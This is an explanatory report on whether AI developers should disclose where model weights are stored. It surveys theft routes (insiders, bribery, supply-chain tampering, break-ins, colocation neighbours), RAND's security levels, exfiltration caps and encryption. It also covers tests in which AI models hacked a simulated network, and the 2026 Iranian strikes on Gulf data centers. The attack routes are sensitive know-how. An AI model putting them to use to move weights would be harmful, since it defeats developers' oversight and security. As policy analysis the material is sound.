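# Disclosing where AI model weights are stored: security, privacy and accountability

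## Model weights, where copies are kept, and who could be told

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a set of large files. The files hold the model's weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable computers. At any moment the weights of a commercial model are on particular disks and chips in particular buildings, and the developer, the company that trained the model, has at least some idea which ones. Whether anyone else should know is a newer question, and the answer depends largely on how precise the information is and who gets it. Telling a stranger that the weights are somewhere in Europe reveals far less than telling them which hall of which building.

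### What weights are and why developers guard them

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), in its report on openly available models, describes weights as numerical values that determine a model's output for a given input. The model turns a user's text into numbers, then multiplies and adds those numbers together with the weights, layer after layer, to predict the next word. Training means showing the model many examples and adjusting the weights after each batch to improve its predictions. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and the only way to get them legitimately is to do the training.

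In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), a US nonprofit research organization, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Using a trained model costs far less, at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), according to the same report. Someone who steals the weights therefore avoids the expense of the data, the research and almost all of the computing. The thief still needs some chips and knowledge of the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), though RAND thought the structure of the weights might reveal the architecture.

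Developers keep model weights secret for two reasons, money and public safety. They train their models to refuse certain requests and monitor how customers use them, but both controls fail once an outsider runs a private copy. Most of the leading US developers keep their weights private and offer "closed" models, which users can reach only through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send a prompt and receive an answer. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed to sell shares in October 2026, it warned investors that hostile states or its own insiders could gain access to its proprietary data, including information about its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

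Weights are unusual among a developer's secrets because they are stored in specific places. A later RAND report contrasts them with what it calls algorithmic insights, the know-how of building models. A company can concentrate its weights on a few secured servers, but know-how spreads through code, documents and conversation, so it has no definite location.

### How large the files are

The size of a model's files is the number of its parameters multiplied by the storage each one takes. Parameters are the individual learned numbers, so for practical purposes the parameter count is the number of weights. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, comes to:

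1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 1 byte = 1,000,000,000,000 bytes, or about one terabyte.

*moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), lists the files of Kimi K2, a one-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 958.52 gigabytes, or about one byte per parameter. Developers choose how many bytes to use for each parameter, and they often round the numbers more coarsely to save space. Using two bytes each would double the total. The model card for *Kimi K3*, Moonshot's 2026 successor, lists 2.8 trillion parameters with weights in a four-bit format, or half a byte each, which gives about 1.4 terabytes plus a little overhead. Developers of closed models seldom publish parameter counts, so open models like these are the best available guide to their size.

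A terabyte is a lot of data to send out of a building unnoticed, and RAND counted the size of model weights as a help to defenders. But a portable hard drive holds about that much. A terabyte also moves quickly inside a data center, a building or campus that houses servers. Moonshot's tool for distributing weights, *Checkpoint-engine*, can update Kimi K2 across thousands of chips in about 20 seconds, according to its description.

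### How one model becomes many copies

The first copies of a model's weights are made during training. A training run can occupy thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, for weeks or months. Hardware fails during that time, so engineers save the state of the run at intervals, and each saved state is called a checkpoint. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026), a paper on training at scales up to 12,288 GPUs, describes checkpointing for models in the trillion-parameter range. Its system saves the weights together with the optimizer state, which the training procedure needs in order to resume, so a checkpoint takes up more space than the weights alone. The system also splits each checkpoint into pieces, called shards, and stores each shard's position in the whole, so engineers can reload the checkpoint on a different arrangement of machines. One long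 run can leave many checkpoints, most of them earlier, weaker versions of the final model.

Archived copies include backups and the weights of models no longer on sale. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, and to do the same from then on for models in significant internal use. It retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, and *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes this as the company's first full retirement under the new process. Weights may need secure storage for years after customers lose access to a model.

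For a popular model, far more copies of the weights are in the servers that answer users than anywhere else. These servers have to keep the weights in memory the whole time because they cannot fetch them from secure storage for each question. A large model does not fit on one chip, so a group of chips shares a single copy. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), a post about open-source software for running models, describes groups of eight GPUs that each hold all of Kimi K3. One group reads incoming prompts and passes its work to as many as four others, which write the answers independently. Each group needs its own full set of weights, so even this test arrangement uses up to five copies on up to forty GPUs. A copy can also be spread more widely. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used units of 4 servers for reading prompts and 18 servers for writing answers, with some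 parts of the model duplicated inside a unit, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025).

Most developers do not own all of these servers. According to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a paper on protecting weights in memory, a model's weights change constantly during training and stay in a small number of tightly managed clusters. Once the model goes on sale, fixed copies multiply across rented chips in other companies' data centers and stay loaded for long periods. Developers have tended to use more outside hosts over time. In October 2023 OpenAI said it did not distribute its unreleased and proprietary weights beyond itself and Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. By 2026 Anthropic was training and running Claude on three families of chip, and customers could buy it through Amazon,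 Google and Microsoft.

A thief needs only one complete copy of a model's weights, so every extra server that holds them is one more to defend. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that a single compromised server can do severe damage. (Exfiltration means moving weights out of the systems where they are supposed to stay.) But someone who wants to destroy the model must reach every copy, including archives.

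All of this concerns closed models. If a developer publishes the weights, as Moonshot did with both Kimi models, anyone can download them and pass them on, and the developer cannot recall them. NTIA gives the example of the French company Mistral AI, which released a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. RAND concludes that securing particular copies of a public model has no value. A list of their locations would also have little value, though the largest open models mostly run in commercial data centers because few people own machines big enough for them.

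### How precisely a place can be described

A statement about where weights are can be vague or exact. Five levels are useful, and the examples below are invented.

| Level of detail | What someone would learn |
|---|---|
| Country | The weights are in Canada. |
| Cloud region | They are in a cloud company's region around one Canadian city. |
| Site | They are in one particular data center in that region. |
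| Room | They are in one hall, or one locked cage, of that data center. |
| Logical location | They are on a given machine, in a given account, at a given network path. |

A cloud region is the broad area, such as a metropolitan area or a state, that a cloud company names when it says where a service runs. The large cloud companies publish lists of their regions. Some statements about location are vaguer than anything in the table. For example, the model card that NVIDIA (2026) published for its compressed version of Kimi K3 lists "Deployment Geography" as "Global".

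Logical location comes last because it is the most specific, but it is a different kind of fact from the others. It matters to someone attacking over a network, who may never learn the street, while the building matters to a burglar or a bomber. Knowing the logical location also does not always reveal the physical one. A developer that rents servers may know the exact account and file path but only the region where the building is, and a cloud company can move the work to another machine without changing the path.

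"Location" can also refer to two different things. The site location is where a data center is, regardless of what it holds. The model-to-site link is the fact that a particular model's weights are held at a particular site. A data center is a very large building with a heavy power supply, so its neighbors, the local utility and the planning office generally know where it is, but they need not know whose models run inside. In colocation, where several companies rent space for their servers in one data center, even someone who reads the name on the gate may learn little about what is inside.

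The link between a model and a building is also much less stable. Buildings last for decades, but *Checkpoint-engine* has a mode for supplying weights to new groups of servers as they join a running service, so the set of machines holding a model can change within a day. A published list of links could be out of date before anyone read it, at least for serving copies. Archives and large training clusters move less, so a leaked link to one of them would stay useful for longer. Sometimes the link can be guessed from the site alone. If a developer announces a campus built for its own use, anyone can guess which company's models are there, though not necessarily which model or in which hall.

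### Who could be told, and why

The narrowest audience is the developer's own staff, most of whom do not need to know where the weights are. An internal register is the developer's list of every device and place that holds its weights, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a commitment to keep one. The next audience is customers, who may want a promise that a service runs in a certain region. The third is a regulator, which could receive the information through confidential reporting, meaning that it must keep the information from the public. The fourth is another state, and the last is everyone, through public disclosure. Cloud companies fall outside this order because they own many of the buildings and so know the site without being told, although they may not know which model a rented machine is running.

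The case for telling another state where a company's model weights are stored comes from proposals for AI treaties. Because monitoring a model's use means monitoring every running instance of it, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests confining the weights to a few physical locations, perhaps the data center that trained the model and a handful of others, under security that another party can check. This would require telling that party which sites hold the model, and keeping far fewer copies than a model sold through three clouds has today. The paper adds that security good enough to withstand the most capable states could take many years to build.

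Disclosing where model weights are stored could help a thief choose which building, supplier or employee to target. It could also help an attacker destroy the servers, interrupting a service that many people rely on and endangering those who work there. Less visibly, someone could alter the weights instead of stealing them; RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists degraded performance and targeted attacks among the results of tampering. Weights can also retain personal data from the training material, so a theft may expose that data as well as the developer's product.

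Disclosure also has uses, which call for different amounts of detail. Officials who enforce export controls or data-protection law need to know which country the weights are in, and sometimes who runs the site. After a break-in, an existing register helps investigators find the affected machines quickly. An auditor checking a developer's security claims has to know which sites to inspect. People who live beside a data center have an interest in its power use, noise and fire risk, and perhaps in whether it is a likely target. For most of these purposes, the site's location is enough without the model's name.

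No law in force in December 2026 appears to require a developer to tell the public where it stores a model's weights. The nearest US example is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, which covers developers of the most capable models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), large developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer. That item does not cover where the weights are stored. SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, according to another firm, DLA Piper (2025). These include unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their exfiltration, where death or injury results. Such a report might well name a storage location, but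 it would go to the state agency after the incident. A separate California law, AB 2013, requires public documentation of training data, as Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* sets out. Even a developer that included its storage sites in an SB 53 framework would probably not have to publish them, since the law permits redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

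## How knowing the place helps someone steal weights

A published location would be close to useless to a thief who works entirely over networks, but it could help one who needs somebody in or near the right building. Much of the later writing on the subject takes its vocabulary from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report that lists the ways weights could be stolen, ranks the attackers and describes five levels of defense.

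### RAND's list of routes and its five levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights. These range from exploiting unpatched software and using stolen passwords to bribery, armed break-ins and military takeover. The researchers included a method if they found evidence that it had been used, or if enough of the experts vouched for it.

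RAND then ranked attackers on a scale of "operational capacity", from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the few operations that the most capable states treat as their highest priorities). Each category has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which is the protection needed to stop that kind of attacker. The last column of the table covers only what each security level requires of the places where weights are stored, a small part of RAND's full benchmarks.

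| Level | Whom it should stop | Where the weights may sit |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Mostly in ordinary cloud data centers |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Only on servers, never on laptops, with monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | In a few centrally managed places, on machines that no other organization shares |
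| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | In guarded setups, physically separate from other systems, with a hardware cap on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | On a completely isolated network, except for copies that serve users |

The experts also scored how feasible each route was for each kind of attacker. They agreed fairly closely about digital attacks and weaker attackers, but disagreed widely about physical access, supply chains and recruiting insiders. RAND's scores are therefore least settled for the routes where knowing an address would matter most.

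RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first revision of a data-center standard aimed at that level. RAND has also applied its scheme to the know-how of building models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same five classes of attacker and lists 44 routes of attack.

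The companies seem to be further behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, puts the leading developers' security at roughly SL3. This is a commentator's estimate, not an audit, but if it is right, these companies can expect to stop criminals but not the more capable state groups. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of raising the standard. They expected the least from self-regulation and the most from a law with government-enforced standards, audits and in-person inspections. Inspectors have to know which building to visit, so this strictest approach would require some confidential reporting of locations.

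### Routes that bypass the building

A remote intruder typically starts with a person or a supplier and works inward. In two of the breaches RAND describes, the attackers did not need to know where the servers were. In one, they broke into LastPass, a company that stores passwords, through software on an employee's home computer and then used that employee's password. In the other, thieves reached the retailer Target's customer data through the network access of its heating and ventilation contractor.

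Someone trying to steal model weights would need their logical location, meaning their address in the system that stores them. Intruders usually learn this once they are inside, and no disclosure proposal would make it public. Knowing the cloud region would help little, because the employees whose access the intruder wants probably work somewhere else.

The known leaks of weights did not depend on access to a particular building either. By 2024 RAND counted one clear case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently. The two incidents involved Meta and Mistral. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later somebody posted the files for anyone to download. In January 2024 a Mistral model appeared online, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of an early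 customer. Both leaks seem to have started from a copy that the developer had deliberately shared, which the security of its own data centers could not protect.

More recently, in April 2026, unauthorized users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access the company had given a contractor, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. They could use the model, but no one has reported that they stole its weights, which would have been a much greater loss.

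This record is sparse and probably skewed. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the major state operations they knew about had never become public. A state that had stolen weights would have strong reason to keep the theft secret, and the developer might never find out.

Disclosing where weights are stored can help an outsider bribe an insider, depending on whom they target. The company's name is enough to approach its researchers, since many of them list their employer online. To approach a night-shift technician, the outsider has to know which data center holds the model, and a published model-to-site link would reveal that. Disclosure doesn't help an engineer with access to the weights, who already knows where they are. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders were a serious risk, and its SL3 benchmark allows only 20 people to make copies of the weights.

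### Routes that need the right building

A thief needs an address to break in. Most of RAND's examples of physical access are undramatic, such as maintenance staff with a reason to be in the room, people posing as cleaners, and old disks that nobody wiped before throwing them out. But RAND also cites a 2007 news story about masked thieves storming a Chicago colocation center that had been robbed before.

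Data center locations are seldom secret, but a thief usually doesn't know which one holds a particular model's weights. A burglar who knows of forty data centers around a city can't plan well without that information. With it, the burglar can concentrate on one building, its guards and its contractors.

Knowing the location also helps an attacker tamper with equipment. To slip an altered part into a developer's servers, an attacker has to know which shipments are going to the right place, or which local firm does the repairs. The best-known precedent is the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's nuclear program, whose control systems were cut off from the internet. According to news reports cited by RAND, the attackers got in through hacked suppliers and, allegedly, a mechanic who plugged in an infected device. When a system is isolated from the network, the obvious way to reach it is through the people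 and goods that enter the building.

Governments need the least help from disclosure. One that can send inspectors or soldiers to a data center on its own territory can find it without being told the location by the developer, so for this risk the country matters far more than the exact address. RAND warns that its analysis mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret, and that developers will have a much harder time in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home. It lists military takeover as one way to get the weights, and cites the Myanmar armed forces' move into the country's telecoms sector.

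### Neighbors in a shared building

Colocation, where companies rent space in a shared data center, gives an attacker a legal way to enter the building. In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, an article in the national security publication Lawfare, Shah and Feldman (2026) argue that an American company could be training its best model one rack away from a Chinese tenant bound by Beijing's intelligence laws. By their figures, colocation sites make up more than 90 percent of the world's public data centers and about a fifth of global computing capacity. They write that short-term contractors constantly swap servers, and that a tenant or technician with regular access could plant a device or replace a part. They also worry about flaws in shared software and cooling systems, and they think all of these attacks are easier overseas, where US rules do not apply and space is so scarce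 that tenants accept whatever is available.

Shah and Feldman cite no case of a neighbor stealing weights. Their two figures also suggest that the typical colocation site is fairly small, while the biggest training runs need whole halls or campuses. But the copies that serve users are spread much more widely, and some may well end up in shared buildings. RAND had already treated sharing as a weakness. At SL3 it wants the developer or a high-end security firm, not the landlord, to handle physical security, and at SL4 it rules out any cloud arrangement that does not give the developer's hardware at least its own room.

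For sites abroad, Shah and Feldman propose a kind of disclosure in which companies handling frontier AI would at least know who their neighbors are. They add that data-center landlords rarely advertise who their tenants are. This makes it harder for a developer to check on the other tenants, but it also protects the developer, since a hostile company can't rent the next rack without knowing which building to choose. A public list of which sites hold which models would remove that protection. A landlord could instead tell a prospective AI tenant, under a confidentiality agreement, who else is in the building.

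### Defenses that do not depend on secrecy

Weights are useful to a thief only if the files get out, and how long that takes is simple arithmetic. One terabyte, roughly the size of Kimi K2, is 8 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries 1 gigabit per second:

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000,000 bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

Copying a terabyte of weights takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second. Some home connections reach a gigabit per second, and an intruder on an unmonitored line that fast could finish in a little over two hours.

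RAND recommends limiting how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. In one of its SL3 examples, researchers may run any code they like on a server that holds the weights, but the server can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, one terabyte would take about 285 years. At SL4, the cap covers every connection between the protected setup and the outside world, and hardware enforces it, for instance through cables that cannot carry more. RAND suggests a yearly limit of around 5 percent of the size of the weights, so that a full copy would take twenty years. But a thief might settle for a compressed version or a quarter of the model, so RAND recommends assuming that the useful size is at least ten times smaller, which cuts the time to two years or less.

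The cap fits archives and research servers better than servers that answer the public. Five percent of one terabyte is 50 gigabytes a year, which allows around 400 tokens per second for a whole site if a token takes up about four bytes. A popular model produces far more. RAND's experts argued heatedly over this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work. A busy serving site needs some other check on outgoing traffic, such as verifying that the answers leaving a server came from the model, as Rinberg and colleagues propose.

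A thief who steals a disk of encrypted weights can't use them without the key, which the developer can keep on a different system in a different building. RAND asks for a dedicated key management system from SL2 upward. But a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long, so a cap on outgoing data does little to stop a thief from sending it out. Being close to the machines can help a thief get the key. RAND cites researchers who recovered keys by measuring a computer's electrical emissions from outside the room.

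A bigger limitation of encryption is that servers have to decrypt the weights to use them. RAND concludes that encryption alone will not stop someone with physical access, who can plant something that waits for a legitimate user to unlock the files. Its experts overwhelmingly favored confidential computing, in which the weights stay encrypted except inside a sealed part of the chip that also generates and holds the key. In 2024, the versions available for GPUs did not yet protect against physical attack.

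All of these defenses work equally well whether or not the public knows the address, but they work less well if the public knows the details of the defenses themselves. In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted memory stick in the street. The airport's location was already public, but the stick contained patrol details, the positions of security cameras and plans for protecting the Queen. At SL4, RAND tells developers to treat details of how they protect their weights as sensitive. A disclosure rule could easily require a site's address without requiring any of those details.

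### Few copies, and what it costs

RAND wants developers to keep weights in a small number of controlled systems. It calls this a precondition for many other forms of security, because a forgotten copy can make them useless. Its examples include a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee whose stolen laptop held the records of 17.5 million people, and Uber, whose less secure backups attackers exploited. In AI, the likely equivalents are leftover training checkpoints and a researcher's temporary copy that was never deleted.

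Keeping weights in "few places" can still mean more than one place. SL3 allows separate copies for training, research and serving users, and at SL4 a protected setup can be as small as a single device or as large as a whole data center. The number of separately managed boundaries seems to matter more than the number of copies. A thousand copies behind one well-monitored boundary may be easier to defend than five copies on five teams' servers.

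Storing weights at fewer sites makes disclosing their location riskier. Learning one of three hundred changing locations helps a thief little. If the model is stored at only three, a list of them is short, stable and extremely useful to a state with the resources to put people near each one. The developers that follow RAND's advice most closely would therefore give away the most by publishing which sites hold their models, although those sites would also be the best guarded.

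Concentrating the weights in a few places also makes it easier to lose the model altogether if someone attacks the buildings to destroy them. RAND's 2024 report excluded that risk and covered only theft and copying. A later RAND list of controls includes regular backups of the weights in secure locations, which adds at least one more place to protect. Developers have to accept some extra risk of theft to be able to recover the model.

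### Whether cheaper hacking makes the address matter less

Remote intrusion has become much easier in 2026. On December 1, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated network belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI gave it stronger protections than its earlier test networks had and did not deliberately plant a way in. Each model started with network access but no login and had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

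GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 each, a hundred attempts would cost less than $17,000. Irregular, a security company that tests models on real software and hardware, reports a similar jump in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any in the top category.

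A developer's network should be harder to attack than Zero Energy. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error let the models start further inside it than intended. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike the systems of most real organizations. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who cautioned that the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The test also did not include moving a terabyte past a cap on outgoing data, which is a different task from gaining administrative control.

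Hacking ability may not stay limited to a few companies' models for long. In earlier tests, AISI found that openly available models trailed the best closed ones in this ability by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025, though it declined to predict whether they would match the latest gains.

For most thieves, then, the address probably matters less than it did. Someone who can try a network a hundred times for the price of a used car has little reason to risk arrest by renting a rack in the right city or bribing a technician. Keeping the address secret also protects the weights less than it used to, because an intruder who gets deep enough into a developer's network can look it up, perhaps in the developer's own register.

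But for the best-defended developers, the address may matter more as hacking gets easier. Their sensible response is to move toward SL5 and disconnect their most valuable copies from outside networks. A state that wanted those copies would then have to go through the building, its staff or its suppliers, and would need to know which building to choose. Better hacking would help there too, since cameras, alarms and door locks also run on software, and an attacker who knows the site can look for its cameras. RAND cites intruders who broke into the systems of the security-camera company Verkada and gained access to live video from its customers' premises.

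## The Gulf drone strikes of 2026 and other attacks on data centers

Destroying a data center takes much less information than stealing from it. An attacker needs only the location, which is usually public for a large data center. In March 2026 Iran attacked commercial data centers in the Gulf, probably without knowing what ran inside them. The attacks, and the threats that followed, are the best evidence so far on whether a data center is safer when outsiders don't know its contents.

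### Damage in the Emirates and Bahrain

The United States and Israel began a joint military campaign against Iran on February 28, 2026. Before dawn the next day, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Another drone came down close to an AWS data center in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon at first mentioned only "objects" that caused "fire and sparks" at one of the UAE sites, and on March 2 it attributed the damage to drone strikes, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. The company's statement, which Fortune (2026) also reported, described structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting.

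Banking, payment and delivery apps failed across the region. A cloud region usually contains several availability zones, which are groups of data centers kept separate so that one accident does not stop them all. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in AWS's UAE region for more than 24 hours, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). AWS waived its charges there for all of March.

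In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, which took the whole region offline. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that on September 15 AWS announced it could not recover data held only in the Bahrain region, or only in one of the three UAE zones. The damage in Bahrain had spread over more zones than the region's backup arrangements could withstand. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups if they had them.

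Amazon said customers had lost data and resources, but not whether these included any AI model's weights. Weights stored the same way would have been lost too. A developer that kept its only archive of a retired model in one region, even with copies in every zone, could lose it in a single war. The obvious precaution is to keep another copy in a distant country. A list of storage locations would help someone trying to erase the model only if it covered every copy, and an attacker who only wants to interrupt a service may not need a list.

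### What Iran said it was attacking

Amazon attributed the damage to its Bahrain data center to a strike nearby, but the Iranian agency Fars announced that Iran had deliberately targeted the center to find out what part such centers play in the enemy's military and intelligence work (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). Amazon declined to comment. The US military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks, but Kahn found no public information on whether the strikes had affected any military computing.

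The evidence that Iran meant to hit data centers is stronger for the UAE than for Bahrain. In *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia of RUSI, a British defense institute, judge it highly likely that the two UAE strikes were deliberate, because Iran had been fairly precise elsewhere in the Gulf and a data center is a big target. They attribute the Bahrain damage to debris from a nearby strike. Iran may therefore have hit the Bahrain building, the only one that Fars specifically claimed, by accident.

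Later claims are harder to check. Iran claimed to have struck an Oracle data center in Dubai on April 2, and Dubai's media office denied it the same day. On July 21 the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Neither Amazon nor Bahrain had responded when NDTV Profit published *Iran Targets Amazon Data Infrastructure In Bahrain*, and nobody had independently verified the claim. Iran benefits from exaggerating its strikes, while the companies and the Gulf states that host them have business reasons to say little.

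Iran also published its intended targets. In March, Tasnim, a news agency with ties to the IRGC, posted a list of about 30 places across the Middle East that it called "enemy technology infrastructure", according to Euronews (2026). They belonged to companies including Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, NVIDIA, IBM and Palantir. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US research institute, counted 29 technology facilities in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE, as cited in Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026). Several places on Tasnim's list were not data centers, including Palantir's main office in Tel Aviv, Amazon and Microsoft offices there, and an NVIDIA engineering center.

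On March 31 the IRGC went further and named 18 companies, including Apple and Meta, that it accused of helping to plan and monitor targets for US strikes, according to Capacity's *Iran’s IRGC lists US tech firms as ‘potential targets’* (2026). The accusation was against the companies as a whole, whatever their individual buildings contained, so a company could not have answered it by showing that one of its data centers was harmless.

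### The threat to the Stargate campus

On April 3, Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari of the IRGC released a video threatening to destroy Stargate UAE, a planned AI campus in the desert south of Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle were to operate it. The video opens with a blurred satellite view of the site, then switches to sharp night-vision footage of the campus. A caption reads: "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google."

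The Next Web describes this as the first time the IRGC had named a particular installation for destruction. Zolfaghari said the attack would come only if the United States first bombed Iranian power plants and desalination plants, as President Trump had threatened. Iran had not attacked the campus when the article appeared three days later.

Blurring a map does little to hide a campus that covers about 19 square kilometers. Outside researchers find such places in commercial satellite images. The project's backers had also announced the location, the companies involved and the planned size, because they wanted investors and customers to know.

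The campus also held no weights when Iran threatened it in April, because it was still under construction and its first phase was due to start running at the end of 2026. OpenAI's link to the campus was less certain than the headlines implied. More than six months after the March strikes, OpenAI still had not signed a lease, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. An outsider who guessed from the press releases that OpenAI's models would be there could be wrong, but the campus would be in just as much danger.

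The war has changed the plans for protecting these sites more than it has changed what people know about them. UAE officials have suggested putting data centers underground, which would cost much more, and placing drone defenses nearby. Iran's Mehr News Agency claims, in a Persian article, that the UAE now plans to spread its facilities across more distant and better fortified sites instead of building one giant campus. This would reduce the loss from any one strike, but it would also mean guarding the weights against theft at more sites.

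The threat returned in the autumn. On November 30, Cook (2026), in *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*, reported that Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, had threatened US-linked data centers in the Middle East if Washington ordered new strikes. Rezaei told CNN that attacking them could set off the "greatest economic crisis of the century". He named no sites and did not say that anyone had ordered an attack, according to IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'*. He spoke of American investments and wealth, which are at risk in any expensive American-owned building.

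### Whether secrecy about contents helped

Jarnecki and Sylvia think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the US or Israeli military used the buildings it hit. The biggest cloud companies don't publish client lists or disclose where they host each client's work, and they can move that work between regions. Iran would therefore have had little confidence that the strikes would weaken its enemies' forces.

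RUSI offers three reasons why Iran might have attacked anyway. First, Gulf states have spent heavily to attract American technology companies, and a burning data center damages their reputation as a safe place to invest. Attacks also use up scarce air defenses and may hurt US share prices. Second, Iran may have wanted to hit something of military use, or to learn from the effects whether it had. This is the only one of the three reasons that depends on what the building contained. Third, the outages frightened people and made the war part of daily life.

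One reading of this episode is that secrecy worked, because if the US military had a system in the Gulf region, Iran could not pick out the right building. Another is that secrecy put every building at risk, because Iran could plausibly call any of them military. An invented example illustrates how both can be true. Suppose thirty data centers might hold a military AI system, and only one does. An attacker who can hit two of them, chosen blindly, has a 2 in 30 chance (about 7 percent) of hitting the system and is certain to hit at least one building that has nothing to do with the military. If a public list named the right building, the attacker could destroy the system with one strike and would have no military reason to hit the other twenty-nine.

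In this example, secrecy protects the system by spreading the danger to its neighbors. The military or the company that owns the model benefits, while the banks, hospitals and night-shift staff in the other buildings bear the risk. They cannot object because the secret is kept from them too.

This assumes an attacker who cares which building it hits and has few weapons to waste, which describes Iran poorly. Iran sent more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE during the war, according to the Wall Street Journal article. An analyst quoted by Reuters, and in turn by The Next Web, asked who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could take out. That building costs four million times as much as the drone, so a strike can be worthwhile even if the attacker is wrong about what is inside.

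The July claim supports the same conclusion. The IRGC said it was retaliating for US air strikes on the Darkhovin nuclear power plant, which it called a non-military facility still under construction, according to AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain*. Amazon's Bahrain region had gone completely offline in April, so if the missiles did hit an Amazon building there, it was probably doing little or no work.

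On this evidence, the contents mattered less to Iran than the owner's nationality, which is public for a company like Amazon. Secrecy about the contents probably did not affect whether these buildings were attacked. It would matter much more against an attacker with a narrower aim, such as destroying the one model that an enemy's intelligence service relies on, because a published link between model and site would help that attacker find the target. There is already a motive for such an attack, since several news organizations have reported that the US military used Claude for intelligence assessments and target identification during its strikes on Iran.

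The law of war gives some support to the idea that a company could protect a data center by announcing that it does no military work there. Attackers must distinguish civilian objects from military ones, and they may not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. A data center with both civilian and military uses can be a lawful target if it meets these tests, as RUSI explains, though even a real military workload would not necessarily justify the harm to everyone else who depends on it. Mehr News Agency takes a position that suits Iran, arguing that a data center serving both the economy and military aims has lost its civilian immunity.

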